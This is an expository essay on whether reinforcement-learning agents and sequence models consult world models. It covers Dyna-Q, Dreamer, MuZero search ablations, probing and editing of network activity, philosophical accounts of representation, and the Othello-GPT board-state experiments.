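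Their main example of success is a single neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its activation showed whether the review so far was positive or negative, so the readout is very simple. No single input character reveals the writer's mood, and neither does the next character, which is all the network has to predict. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive. The neuron therefore meets the causal condition too, though it doesn't determine which character comes next.

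A network trained to judge whether a review is positive or negative fails the test. A probe might recover the writer's mood from the network's middle layers just as accurately, but the network was trained to output that mood, so the world model isn't emergent.

These conditions guard well against reading too much into a probe, but even a network that meets all of them may be unable to plan. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave the effects of actions out of them. The neuron in the review network represents the writer's mood so far but does not predict how that mood would change if the next sentence were different, so in the terms used here it is a state representation. An agent in the maze could also meet every condition by working out its position from a picture and using that position to look up a stored turn.

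### What simulating consequences requires

To simulate consequences, an agent needs predictions that depend on its action. Some systems described as world models don't obviously provide them. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation research, reports that the chip company NVIDIA defines world models as systems that learn how an environment behaves and generate videos of it, while other researchers require predictions that depend on actions. A video generator trained on recordings of an agent that always turns left at S might produce a realistic film of the next few seconds, but the agent in the film would turn left, so nobody could use it to find out what lies to the right. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a plausible future "establishes neither faithful action control nor decision utility".

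Writing the definition as a formula doesn't remove this difficulty. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual three parts of a world model, which are probability distributions for the next state, the observation and the reward. It then argues that many tasks formally fit this definition without serving the purpose of a world model.

An agent that looks more than one step ahead also needs predictions it can chain, using the result of one as the starting point for the next. A stored value can't be chained because it gives an amount of reward rather than a state to predict from. The successor representation's row for turning left has a similar problem, since it lists visits over the whole future instead of the next place. Rescaling the row to add up to 1 turns it into probabilities, and Carvalho and colleagues describe agents that use such "successor models" to sample a distant future state. An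 agent could jump to that state and continue predicting from there, but it wouldn't know how many steps it had skipped, and the prediction would be valid only if it followed the same policy in the meantime.

The predictions need not be realistic in every detail or cover the whole environment. If the passage from A to G is closed, an agent at S could compare both routes using only five predictions: going left leads to A, continuing from A leads nowhere, going right leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to G.

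## Planning at the moment of choice and planning during training

An agent at S could make those five predictions just before it turns, which would be decision-time planning. It could also have made them during training and kept only the resulting values, which would be background planning. Programmers have built both kinds of agent with explicit models, so they can remove the model at different points and see what the agent can no longer do.

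### Dyna-Q and simulated steps

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a family of agents that learn alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. In Dyna-Q, the model is a table of past outcomes, and the agent repeats four steps:

1. It takes the action with the highest stored value, or now and then a random one, and observes the reward and the next state.
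2. It adjusts the value of that action, just as a model-free agent would.
3. It writes the reward and the next state into the table.
4. It picks a state and action from the table at random, looks up what followed, and adjusts the stored value again. It does this n times before it acts again.

Suppose every value in the two-route maze starts at zero, both routes are open, and the agent turns right on its first run. The steps from S to B and from B to C bring no reward and lead to places with a value of zero, so their own values stay at zero. The step from C to G brings a reward of 1, and the usual halfway adjustment raises its value to 0.5. A model-free agent would stop updating its values there, and the value of turning right at S would stay at zero until the third run.

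The Dyna-Q agent now has three entries in its table. If n is 3 and the agent happens to draw them in the most useful order, its values change as follows.

| Simulated step | Old value | Moves halfway toward | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to G | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.338 |
| S to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.338 = 0.304 | 0.152 |

Turning right has a positive value after a single run. If the steps had been simulated in the opposite order, the agent would have updated the step from S to B while B's value was still zero, so the value of that step would have stayed at zero. With many more simulated steps, the order stops mattering and the three values approach 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The value of turning left stays at zero, however long the agent practises, until a random action takes it left and adds that route to the table.

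Simulated steps can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. In one demonstration with a 47-cell maze, an agent without simulated steps needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated steps per real step it needed about five runs, and with fifty it needed three.

When it chooses, though, the agent only compares stored values. Once those values have settled, a programmer could delete the table and the agent would keep taking the same turns. Correcting the table to show a closed passage also wouldn't affect the agent's choices until it had run more simulated steps.

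### Dreamer's imagined practice

Dreamer, a series of agents that learn from images, uses neural networks in place of the table. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes the third version, in which the world model compresses each image into an internal state and learns to predict later internal states, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. A policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic) then learn entirely from imagined trajectories.

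According to *MuDreamer* (2024), each trajectory starts from a state in the agent's stored experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the actor picks again from the predicted state. The critic learns to estimate the imagined rewards, and training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate. Unlike Dyna-Q, which can only replay steps it has taken, Dreamer can try an action in imagination that it never took in that state.

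After training, the actor produces an action directly. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, note that the Dreamer agents "do not plan through the model at inference time", meaning when they act. A programmer still couldn't delete the whole world model, because the actor takes the internal state as its input, and the networks that read each image and update that state have to keep running. The programmer could remove the part that predicts rewards and the part that fills in for missing images during imagination, and the agent would choose the same actions. The agent would still use a state representation that learning to predict helped to shape, but it never uses that representation to work out what a different action would have led to.

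A policy can learn difficult tasks through imagined practice. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play, with no practice in the game. It substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that had a hundred times as much data, and it beat methods that train a policy to copy the recordings.

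The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, an agent that used its learned model to plan before each action. So the same sort of world model can be used for background planning in one agent and decision-time planning in another.

### Searching before each action

PlaNet's method, model-predictive control, compares sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps. The agent predicts the outcome of each sequence, takes the first action of the best one, and starts again from wherever it ends up. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common version in which a stored value covers everything beyond the last predicted step. With N predicted steps, a sequence scores

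r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹·rₙ₋₁ + γᴺ·v(s)

where the r terms are the N predicted rewards, in order, and v(s) is the estimated value of the last predicted state, s.

With N = 2 in the two-route maze, "left, then on" reaches the goal on the second step and scores 0.9. "Right, then on" ends at C without a reward, but C has a stored value of 1, so the sequence scores 0.81. If the passage from A to G is then marked as closed in the model, the left-hand sequence scores zero and the agent turns right. This choice still depends on the stored value of C, because without it both sequences would score zero after the closure and the agent would have no reason to prefer the open route.

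MuZero, the game-playing program that learns its own model, searches more selectively. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

- An encoder turns what the program observes, such as a Go board, into an internal state.
- A dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state.
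- A prediction function has two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for each action, and the value head estimates the future reward.

Before each move, MuZero runs many simulations from the present state. A simulation follows actions that the program has already examined until it comes to one it hasn't. The dynamics function predicts the result, the value head rates it, and the program passes the rating back along the path, adding rewards and discounting as it goes. Every action on the path keeps an average of the values passed back through it. At each state, the simulation follows the action a with the highest score, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give as

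Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average so far, p(a) is the probability from the policy head, N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken the action, N is the total for all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25. The second term steers the search towards actions with a high p(a) that it has rarely tried.

In a simplified maze example, suppose the passage from A to G is closed. The dynamics function predicts this correctly, but the policy and value heads are out of date. The policy head gives left a probability of 0.6, and the value head still gives A a value of 1. An untried action starts with an average of zero, and the program breaks ties in favour of the more probable action.

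| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Value passed back to S | Average for left | Average for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | S, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | none yet |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.5 | S, A, dead end | 0 | 0.45 | none yet |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.71 | S, A, dead end | 0 | 0.3 | none yet |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.87 | S, B | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.81 |

The next six simulations all go right, bringing the totals to three for left and seven for right. MuZero picks its real action according to these counts, so it will probably turn right even though its policy head gave left a higher probability. The predicted dead end changed the choice, so this is a clear case of consulting a model. In real games, MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in Go, chess and shogi, and 50 in Atari.

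### Turning search results into a policy

MuZero also plans in the background, because it learns from its own searches. After the search at S, training moves the policy head from 60 percent left toward the 30 percent that the simulations gave. The value head learns from the rewards that follow and from the search's value estimates, so its rating of A falls too. The next search starts from better heads and usually gives better results, which the heads then learn from. Training a policy to reproduce a search's results is called distillation.

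A well-trained policy head can then choose an action without any search. The encoder processes the maze, the policy head outputs a probability for each action, and the dynamics function never runs. An agent that acts this way has an explicit world model but doesn't use it to choose.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tried this on Atari games. The policy head played well by itself, and more simulations brought slight gains that levelled off at around 100 simulations. Longer searches helped much more in Go. They suggested that the Atari policy had learned "to internalise the benefits of search". It is unclear from this phrase whether the policy has learned to do some searching itself, like the chess network that emulates a planner.

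"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" also tests what the model contributed during training by comparing MuZero with a similar network trained on the game Ms. Pacman with an ordinary model-free method. That network learned far more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. Its training left out both the search and the practice in predicting rewards and values several steps ahead, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

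### Removing search from MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues distinguished more carefully between using search to produce training targets, to choose the actions that generate training experience, and to choose actions in the final test. They trained versions of MuZero that differed in which of these uses they included. The versions were trained on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated bodies to control. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100 percent.

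| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None beyond one-step use of the model for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

Search during training nearly doubled the score of the one-step version, and most of this gain remained when the policy head acted alone at test time. Adding search at test time made little difference on most tasks, but it was crucial in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum upright. Sokoban did not benefit strongly from it, though it seems to require planning as much as any other game tested.

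One reason may be that planning had little left to improve, since MuZero's policy was strong by the end of training. According to *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), decision-time planning helps most when the policy or value function is weak and the model is accurate. An inaccurate model doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real game simulator, more search raised the median score by only about two percentage points.

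Even with the real simulator, a less selective search did much worse in Sokoban than the policy head alone. This search looked one step ahead along each of the five possible actions and took the one with the highest estimated value. The likely cause is that the value head had little training on positions that the policy rarely reaches, so it overrated some bad actions, and the search, which tried every action, chose them.

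These tests mostly used the tasks the agents had trained on, which favours a stored policy. The experimenters also tested agents on unfamiliar mazes in the simplified Pacman. There, search with the real simulator helped somewhat, especially when the agent had trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved.

### What MuZero's model can predict

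MuZero's training pushes its model to predict values accurately, in line with value equivalence, but doesn't require it to reproduce the environment. Jinke He and colleagues tested whether the model does predict values accurately. They trained 80 agents on three tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout) and compared the rewards the models predicted with the rewards the same actions actually produced.

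The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were nearly perfect one or a few steps ahead, but the errors grew over longer horizons. The researchers also tested every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the same agent's later, better behaviour. These errors limit planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

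They also let the program search without guidance, replacing the policy head's probabilities with equal ones and the value head's ratings with random play inside the model. With the learned model, this search worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. Restoring the policy head kept the search near familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. The search could then improve on the policy head in the pole and landing tasks, though much less than a search with an exact model could. In Breakout it still couldn't improve on the policy head.

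So even an explicit model that a program consults before every move may be no use as a general simulator. It predicts the consequences of actions close to those the agent would already choose, but becomes unreliable for the unusual alternatives that a planner would most need to check. He et al. studied only MuZero and three tasks, and they expect that models with other training objectives might generalise better.

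### Comparing the two kinds of planning

Neither kind of planning is better in general. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) began with simple versions that store values and models in tables. Their decision-time agent simulates many runs for each possible action, following a fixed policy afterwards, and takes the action with the best average result. This improves on the fixed policy only once. Their background agent, a form of Dyna-Q, trains until its values settle, which gives it the best policy according to the model.

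When both agents have the same model, the background agent does at least as well as the decision-time agent if the model ranks their two policies correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the decision-time agent does at least as well, because it followed the misleading model less far. Tests in a small grid world supported this. Since a tabular model learned from enough varied experience becomes accurate, the background agent eventually does better.

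With neural networks, however, decision-time planning did as well as background planning or better in a set of small navigation tasks. The decision-time agent searched a few steps ahead using values learned only from real steps, while the background agent also learned from simulated steps, some of them wrong. The more the background agent relied on simulated steps, the more slowly it tended to learn, and with simulated steps alone it sometimes never got close to the best policy. Decision-time planning also did better on test mazes that differed from the training mazes, because the agent could improve its policy by searching in the new mazes. Alver and Precup ran these experiments in grid worlds with one modern algorithm of each kind. Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft suggests that simulated experience does less harm when a large network has learned an accurate model.

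Chang and colleagues complicate the case for decision-time planning. They imagine a chain of places with ten actions at each. One action leads onward, and the rest lead to a dead end. An agent has a perfect model and perfect values, and it samples m random sequences of n actions. With A actions at each place, the chance that at least one sequence stays on the chain is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 1,000 samples, the chance of finding a good sequence is about 63 percent for three steps and about one in ten million for ten. An agent that read off the values at each place would never go wrong. Practical planners sample less blindly, but an accurate model still doesn't help if the search misses the good sequences.

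Chang and colleagues compared two similar agents for controlling simulated bodies. TD-MPC2 searches with its learned model before each action. MR.Q also learns to predict the next internal state, but only to give its value function better features, and it never looks ahead. When they added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, its average score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 on one set of tasks and from 0.84 to 0.65 on another, even though MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. The search chose actions that the value function overestimated, much as the one-step search had in Sokoban. Taking the lowest of ten value estimates largely solved the problem, and the corrected agent with search beat MR.Q without search on three of the four sets of tasks.

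Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a related failure. Most planners that generate states to aim for pursue targets that the agent can't reach. Adding a learned check that rejects such targets improved several kinds of planner.

The computation needed for decision-time planning is also falling. Sommer and Schilling trained a network to improve a sequence of actions by repeatedly running it through a world model. The network matched or beat existing planners while simulating nine sequences per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest of them. They didn't compare it with agents like Dreamer, so their results don't show whether it beats a policy trained in the background.

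### Policies that needed a model only in training

A world model can therefore be important for training a policy that doesn't use one when it acts. MuZero's policy head reached a median of 90.3 percent when trained with search and 46.7 percent when training used the model for only one step. Dreamer 4 could not practise in the game, so without its model it could have copied the recordings but couldn't have tried anything else. In such cases, it is reasonable to say that the agent's skill depended on planning, even though the agent does not plan when it chooses an action.

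"Necessary" is still a strong word here, because the experiments compare particular methods with limited data and training. A model-free agent with more of either might reach the same policy. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that some of their tasks may not need model-based learning at all.

These policies resemble a chess player who works out an opening at home and plays it from memory the next day. Her moves come from careful analysis that she doesn't repeat at the board. If her opponent plays something she hasn't prepared for, she can start to calculate, but a policy that holds only the results of earlier planning can't. This difference matters to safety arguments about systems that might make new plans of their own. However, a network that learns from search results might not only store them. Its policy head might also have learned to calculate, and removing the explicit model would not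 reveal this, because the calculation would take place in the remaining layers.

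## The difference between having a world model and consulting it

To find out whether MuZero's policy head has learned to calculate, researchers would have to study the activity in its layers. Their findings could support claims of very different strength. The main claims are listed below from weakest to strongest, and each builds on those before it.

1. Researchers can decode a fact about the world from the network's activity. The evidence is a probe that gets the fact right on examples outside its training data.
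2. The network's output depends on that activity. If researchers change the activity to fit a different fact, the output changes to match.
3. Some of the activity represents states that do not exist yet and that depend on what the agent does. A probe can read where the agent will be next, and the reading changes if researchers force a different action in the same situation.
4. The network represents such states for more than one option. Before the agent turns, a probe can read where left would lead and also where right would lead.
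5. The network's choice changes when those predictions change. Researchers edit a prediction, and the agent picks the action that the edited prediction favours.

Only the last of these claims is about consulting a model. Experiments on networks trained on Othello support the claim that output depends on a represented board. Bush and colleagues' work on a Sokoban network comes closer to supporting the claim about choice.

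### Reading a fact from the activity

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats a successful probe as evidence that a network's activity h carries information about a property Z. The amount is the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. Suppose the passage from A to G is closed in half of all mazes, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the activity always settles the question, it carries the whole bit. If it allows only a guess that is right 90 percent of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits.

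Any layer that preserves the picture of the maze carries the full bit of information in this sense, which is why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow only simple readouts. Richens and colleagues add that, because researchers train the probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two combined.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued against preferring simple probes, because probing is meant to measure information and a more accurate probe measures it better. In one task, it estimated that the language model BERT carried at most 12 percent more information than a control that looked at each word without its context. But processing a picture cannot add information about what is in it, so measuring information can't show how much work a network has done. A simple probe is more useful for that, because it shows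 which facts the network has put in a form that later layers could easily use.

Even simple probes can pick up a correlate. If mazes with the passage closed also tend to have a longer outer wall, a probe may learn to detect the wall's length instead. Researchers can catch this by testing the probe on mazes with a long wall and an open passage.

Even when a probe reads the right fact, it may be reading something the network does not use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network in which one part of a layer contains a world model and the later layers take their input only from the other part. They think this could easily happen in practice,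 because even a linear probe can draw on many signals in a layer with thousands of units.

### Changing the activity

An intervention can test whether a network uses the information it carries. The simplest is ablation, which switches off some units and measures what the network can no longer do. Ablation is imprecise because a single unit often helps to represent several things. Activation patching is more precise. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run a language model on "The capital of France is" and save its activity. They then run it on the same sentence about Germany, but replace one component's activity with the saved version. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer.

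Harding asks for an edit that removes the information about one property and leaves the activity otherwise unchanged, which is hard to do. For example, when BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ... at us", it correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". It may be using the number of each noun, the structure of the sentence, or both. An edit aimed at the nouns might also disturb the structure, and that unintended change could make BERT choose the wrong verb. In the maze, an edit meant to close a passage might also degrade the information about the agent's position.

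A clean edit can change a network's output without changing the action it chooses. Suppose the maze network has one output that controls the motors and another that produces a caption for its engineers. When researchers edit the activity that represents the passage, the caption changes from "open" to "closed", but the agent still walks left. The network uses the information only to write captions. Many trained agents have several outputs, such as MuZero's policy and value heads, so researchers have to check which ones an edit changes.

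The size of the edit matters too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the pattern affects the output, which seems right. But the behavior of a network held so far outside its normal range may not show how the network works the rest of the time.

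### Predictions that come too late or go unused

Suppose researchers find activity at S that represents B, the next place on the right-hand route, before the agent has moved. This would look like foresight even if the network chose to turn right because of a stored rule and only then, in a later layer, worked out where it was about to be, perhaps so that it could recognise the place on arrival. In that case, forcing the turn to the left would change the prediction to A, because the prediction depends on the action. But editing the prediction so that B is a dead end would not change the turn, because the network had already chosen it.

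Finding predictions for both turns is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. A network may have learned to predict what each action would lead to only because this gave it more useful features, as MR.Q did. And when the layout is in view, the result of turning left can be worked out from the picture, so a probe might be computing it itself.

One case also calls the order of the list into question. An agent might trace only the left-hand route and turn right whenever that route ends at a block. It doesn't meet the claim about several options, because it never predicts what lies on the right, but its choice does depend on a simulated consequence. Most people would probably call this crude planning. It works in a maze with two routes and one block, but fails once both routes can be blocked.

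### Accounts that tie representation to use

Philosophers of mind faced a version of this problem before probes existed. On some theories, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke does about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on these theories, language models face no special obstacle to representing the world. Other theories also require some part of the system to use the information-carrying state as a representation.

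Ruth Millikan's theory of mental content is the best known. It belongs to a family of theories in which content depends partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain that although the magnets point north, they represent the way out of oxygen-rich water, because that is the direction the bacterium needs to go.

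Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, also separates descriptions from directions. A shopping list is a direction because the contents of the bag are supposed to match it, while an inventory is a description because it is supposed to match the contents. She argues that some representations are both at once, and that these are more primitive than a description joined to a direction. Activity that means "closed on the left, so go right" fits this account well. A network could manage with such states without ever representing where a turn leads. A pure description, such as "left leads to A, and A leads nowhere", is useless until something combines it with a goal, which is what a planner does.

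In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it functions as one, as well as what it is about. He called this the job description challenge. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the label should explain something about the system that would otherwise go unexplained. Ramsey counts maps that a system steers by as representations, but not states that merely respond to some feature and trigger a reaction, because those work like a relay in an electrical circuit. In later work quoted in *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), he complained that almost any causal step between a network's input and output now counts as a representation, and called this "an utterly vacuous outlook". By his standard, if editing a network's activity changes its output, that shows only that the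 activity is a causal step.

Yetman's account requires that a system be able to use the information as information about its subject. A street map of Toronto, however accurate, does not meet this condition if somebody can use it only to soak up spilled milk.

Harding turned such ideas into criteria for language models. A network's activity must carry information about a property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the property. The last condition helps explain mistakes. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, this may be because its activity marks "waltzes" as a verb. Likewise, if an agent walks into a block in plain view, researchers can check whether its activity marks the passage as open, and whether correcting the activity makes the agent avoid the block.

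A network that represents only its present situation can meet all of Harding's criteria. The criteria can test whether a network consults a world model if the property represented is the outcome of an action not yet taken and the task is choosing between actions. The disagreement about whether information alone counts as representation then matters less, because under any of these theories, a network that contains predictions but does not use them is not consulting them.

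Claims that an agent represents a goal need similar care. Ward (2026) argues that a state directing behaviour is a representation only if it is separable from particular behaviours. "Get to G" qualifies if it can send the agent left in one maze and right in another, but "turn left" does not because it specifies a single behaviour.

### Editing what an action leads to

To test for consulting, researchers should change what the network expects an action to lead to, and nothing else. If T̂ stands for those expectations, s for the present state and g for the goal, a planner chooses

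a* = argmax Q(s, a; T̂, g)

which means the action a with the highest value Q according to its model. The experiment changes T̂, keeps s and g fixed, and compares the network's new choice with the planner's.

When the maze's layout is visible, a closed passage is part of the present state as well as a fact about where an action leads. To separate the two, we add a red door between A and G and a blue door between C and G to the two-route maze. The network has learned that both kinds of door open when pushed. Researchers find the activity that represents the expected result of pushing a red door and change that result from going through to staying put. Other probes confirm that the network still represents a red door in the same place, its own position at S and the goal at G.

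A planner would lower its value for turning left from 0.9 to zero and turn right. A network that fed the same knowledge about doors into the stored rule "turn right if red doors stick, otherwise left" would also turn right. Further edits distinguish the planner from the network. The table is for an agent that can't turn back.

| Edit | Goal | Value of left | Value of right | Planner turns | Stored rule turns |
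|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | G | 0.9 | 0.81 | left | left |
| Red doors stick | G | 0 | 0.81 | right | right |
| Blue doors stick | G | 0.9 | 0 | left | left |
| Red doors stick | A | 1 | 0 | left | right |
| Left leads to B and right leads to A | G | 0.81 | 0.9 | right | left |

With the goal at A, the agent never needs the red door, so the edit doesn't change a planner's choice. When the two turns swap results, no door has changed, so the rule isn't triggered. A longer rule could cover these cases, but a rule that gave the planner's answer for every edit would have to depend on everything in the model, so following it would mean consulting the model.

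The agent might turn right after the first edit without working out any intermediate states, so researchers need another check that the network simulates consequences. If it does, the activity that represented reaching G by the left-hand route should now represent being stuck at A. The researchers leave the edit in place but restore the old prediction by patching in that activity from an unedited run. If the agent turns left again, the edit changed its choice by changing the prediction. If it still turns right, the knowledge about doors affected the choice by some other path.

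In MuZero this would be fairly easy, because a programmer could alter the dynamics function. In a network with an implicit model, nobody knows in advance where the knowledge is. Several layers may hold copies, and Li and colleagues warn that an effective edit to a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, may have to change more than one layer. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the researchers may have edited the wrong copy. A change in behavior could also come from damage to the network, so they should also try random edits of the same size.

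### The objection that the test is circular

Richens and colleagues object that using this kind of evidence to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. They argue that a researcher who expects behaviour to change consistently after an edit is assuming that the agent copes well when its situation changes. Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, so assuming that ability is nearly the same as assuming the model.

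A good reply is that the researcher doesn't have to assume the agent will respond consistently, because the experiment tests this, and the agent could have kept walking left. The proof by Richens and Everitt does imply that responding consistently to many edits is very close to having a causal model, so the response shouldn't count as independent evidence for one. That isn't a problem if the claim under test is that choices depend on predictions, because that claim is about the response itself.

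The objection is stronger when researchers choose which activity to edit by its effect on the agent's behavior. Suppose they try thousands of changes until one makes the agent turn right, then label the activity they changed "the network's belief that red doors stick." Their only evidence for the label is the right turn they were searching for. They can avoid this by locating the activity with a probe trained without using the agent's choices, and then predicting the results of edits they haven't yet tried.

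Richens and colleagues' method needs no edits. It recovers transition probabilities from the agent's choices between different goals, without looking inside the network. But they say this establishes only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning, so their method can't replace the test here.

Choosing what to compare the network with is harder. An agent may have a good model and plan badly with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, and its choices would then differ from an ideal planner's. Yetman imagines somebody who reliably gets lost because he always holds the map of Toronto the wrong way round, but who is still using the map. Yet if researchers may invent whatever clumsy planner fits the results, they can count almost any behaviour as consulting a model. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign a world model and a set of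 preferences even to an agent that acts at random. The researchers therefore have to choose the planner before making any edits. They can use unedited runs to work out what the agent is heading for and what mistakes it tends to make, then write down the turn they expect after each edit.

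## Board states inside networks trained on Othello and chess moves

Researchers have carried out part of this test on networks trained on lists of board-game moves. They used probes to find a network's representation of the board, edited it, and checked whether the network then predicted moves that are legal in the edited position. Othello-GPT, the best known of these networks, passes with very good results. In most papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers assume that it represents the board and study how it works the board out, how much of the rules it has learned, and whether chess networks are as reliable.

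Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if C4 is empty, D4 holds an opponent's disc and E4 holds one of the player's own, the player can flip D4 by playing C4. A disc can flip many times in a game, so its colour may depend on many earlier moves.

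### Reading and editing an Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the list of squares played so far. The training data didn't include the board, the rules, or which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

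In new games, the top prediction of the random-play version was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. The network can't simply have memorised games, because a version trained on games that start with only three of Othello's four possible first moves still had an error rate of 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 47 percent of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than on an untrained network, but probes with an extra layer were wrong on only 1.7 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe might itself be computing the board. It can't be doing all of the computation, though, because the same kind of probe was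 wrong on about a quarter of squares when the network was untrained.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry. They found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on up to 99.6 percent of squares. The linear probes for black and white had failed for a simple reason. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The network stores

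m = c · t

so a probe has to calculate m · t to recover the colour. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product.

Both groups edited the board in 1,000 test positions of each kind. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity step by step until their probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They had to do this in several successive layers, because otherwise the later layers drew on unedited activity and partly restored the old board. Nanda and colleagues just added a fixed pattern of activity for "mine", "yours" or "empty". If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers counted the illegal moves among the network's eight most probable moves and the legal moves missing from them.

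| Edit | Average errors if the network ignored the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, in positions no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Since the two lists have the same length, each illegal move the network includes means it also misses a legal one. A wrong list therefore has at least two errors, so an average of 0.12 means the whole list was right in at least 94 percent of positions. The result for unreachable positions is especially convincing, because the network can't have seen those boards in training.

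These experiments establish the first two claims on the earlier list, that researchers can decode the board and that the network's output depends on it. They do not establish the third, which concerns future states, because the edited boards all describe the present.

### What Othello-GPT does with the board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives what is now the usual account, in which the earlier layers compute the board state and later ones use it to find the legal moves. In one of these later layers, short rules about the board predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. For example, a neuron might respond when C4 is empty, D4 is "yours" and E4 is "mine".

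To test these rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a particular square legal. In 7.7 percent of cases outside the centre of the board, this cut the network's probability for that square to under 1 percent of its former value. When a different pattern made the square legal, a drop this large occurred in 0.76 percent of cases. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but the network can usually reach the same answer in other ways.

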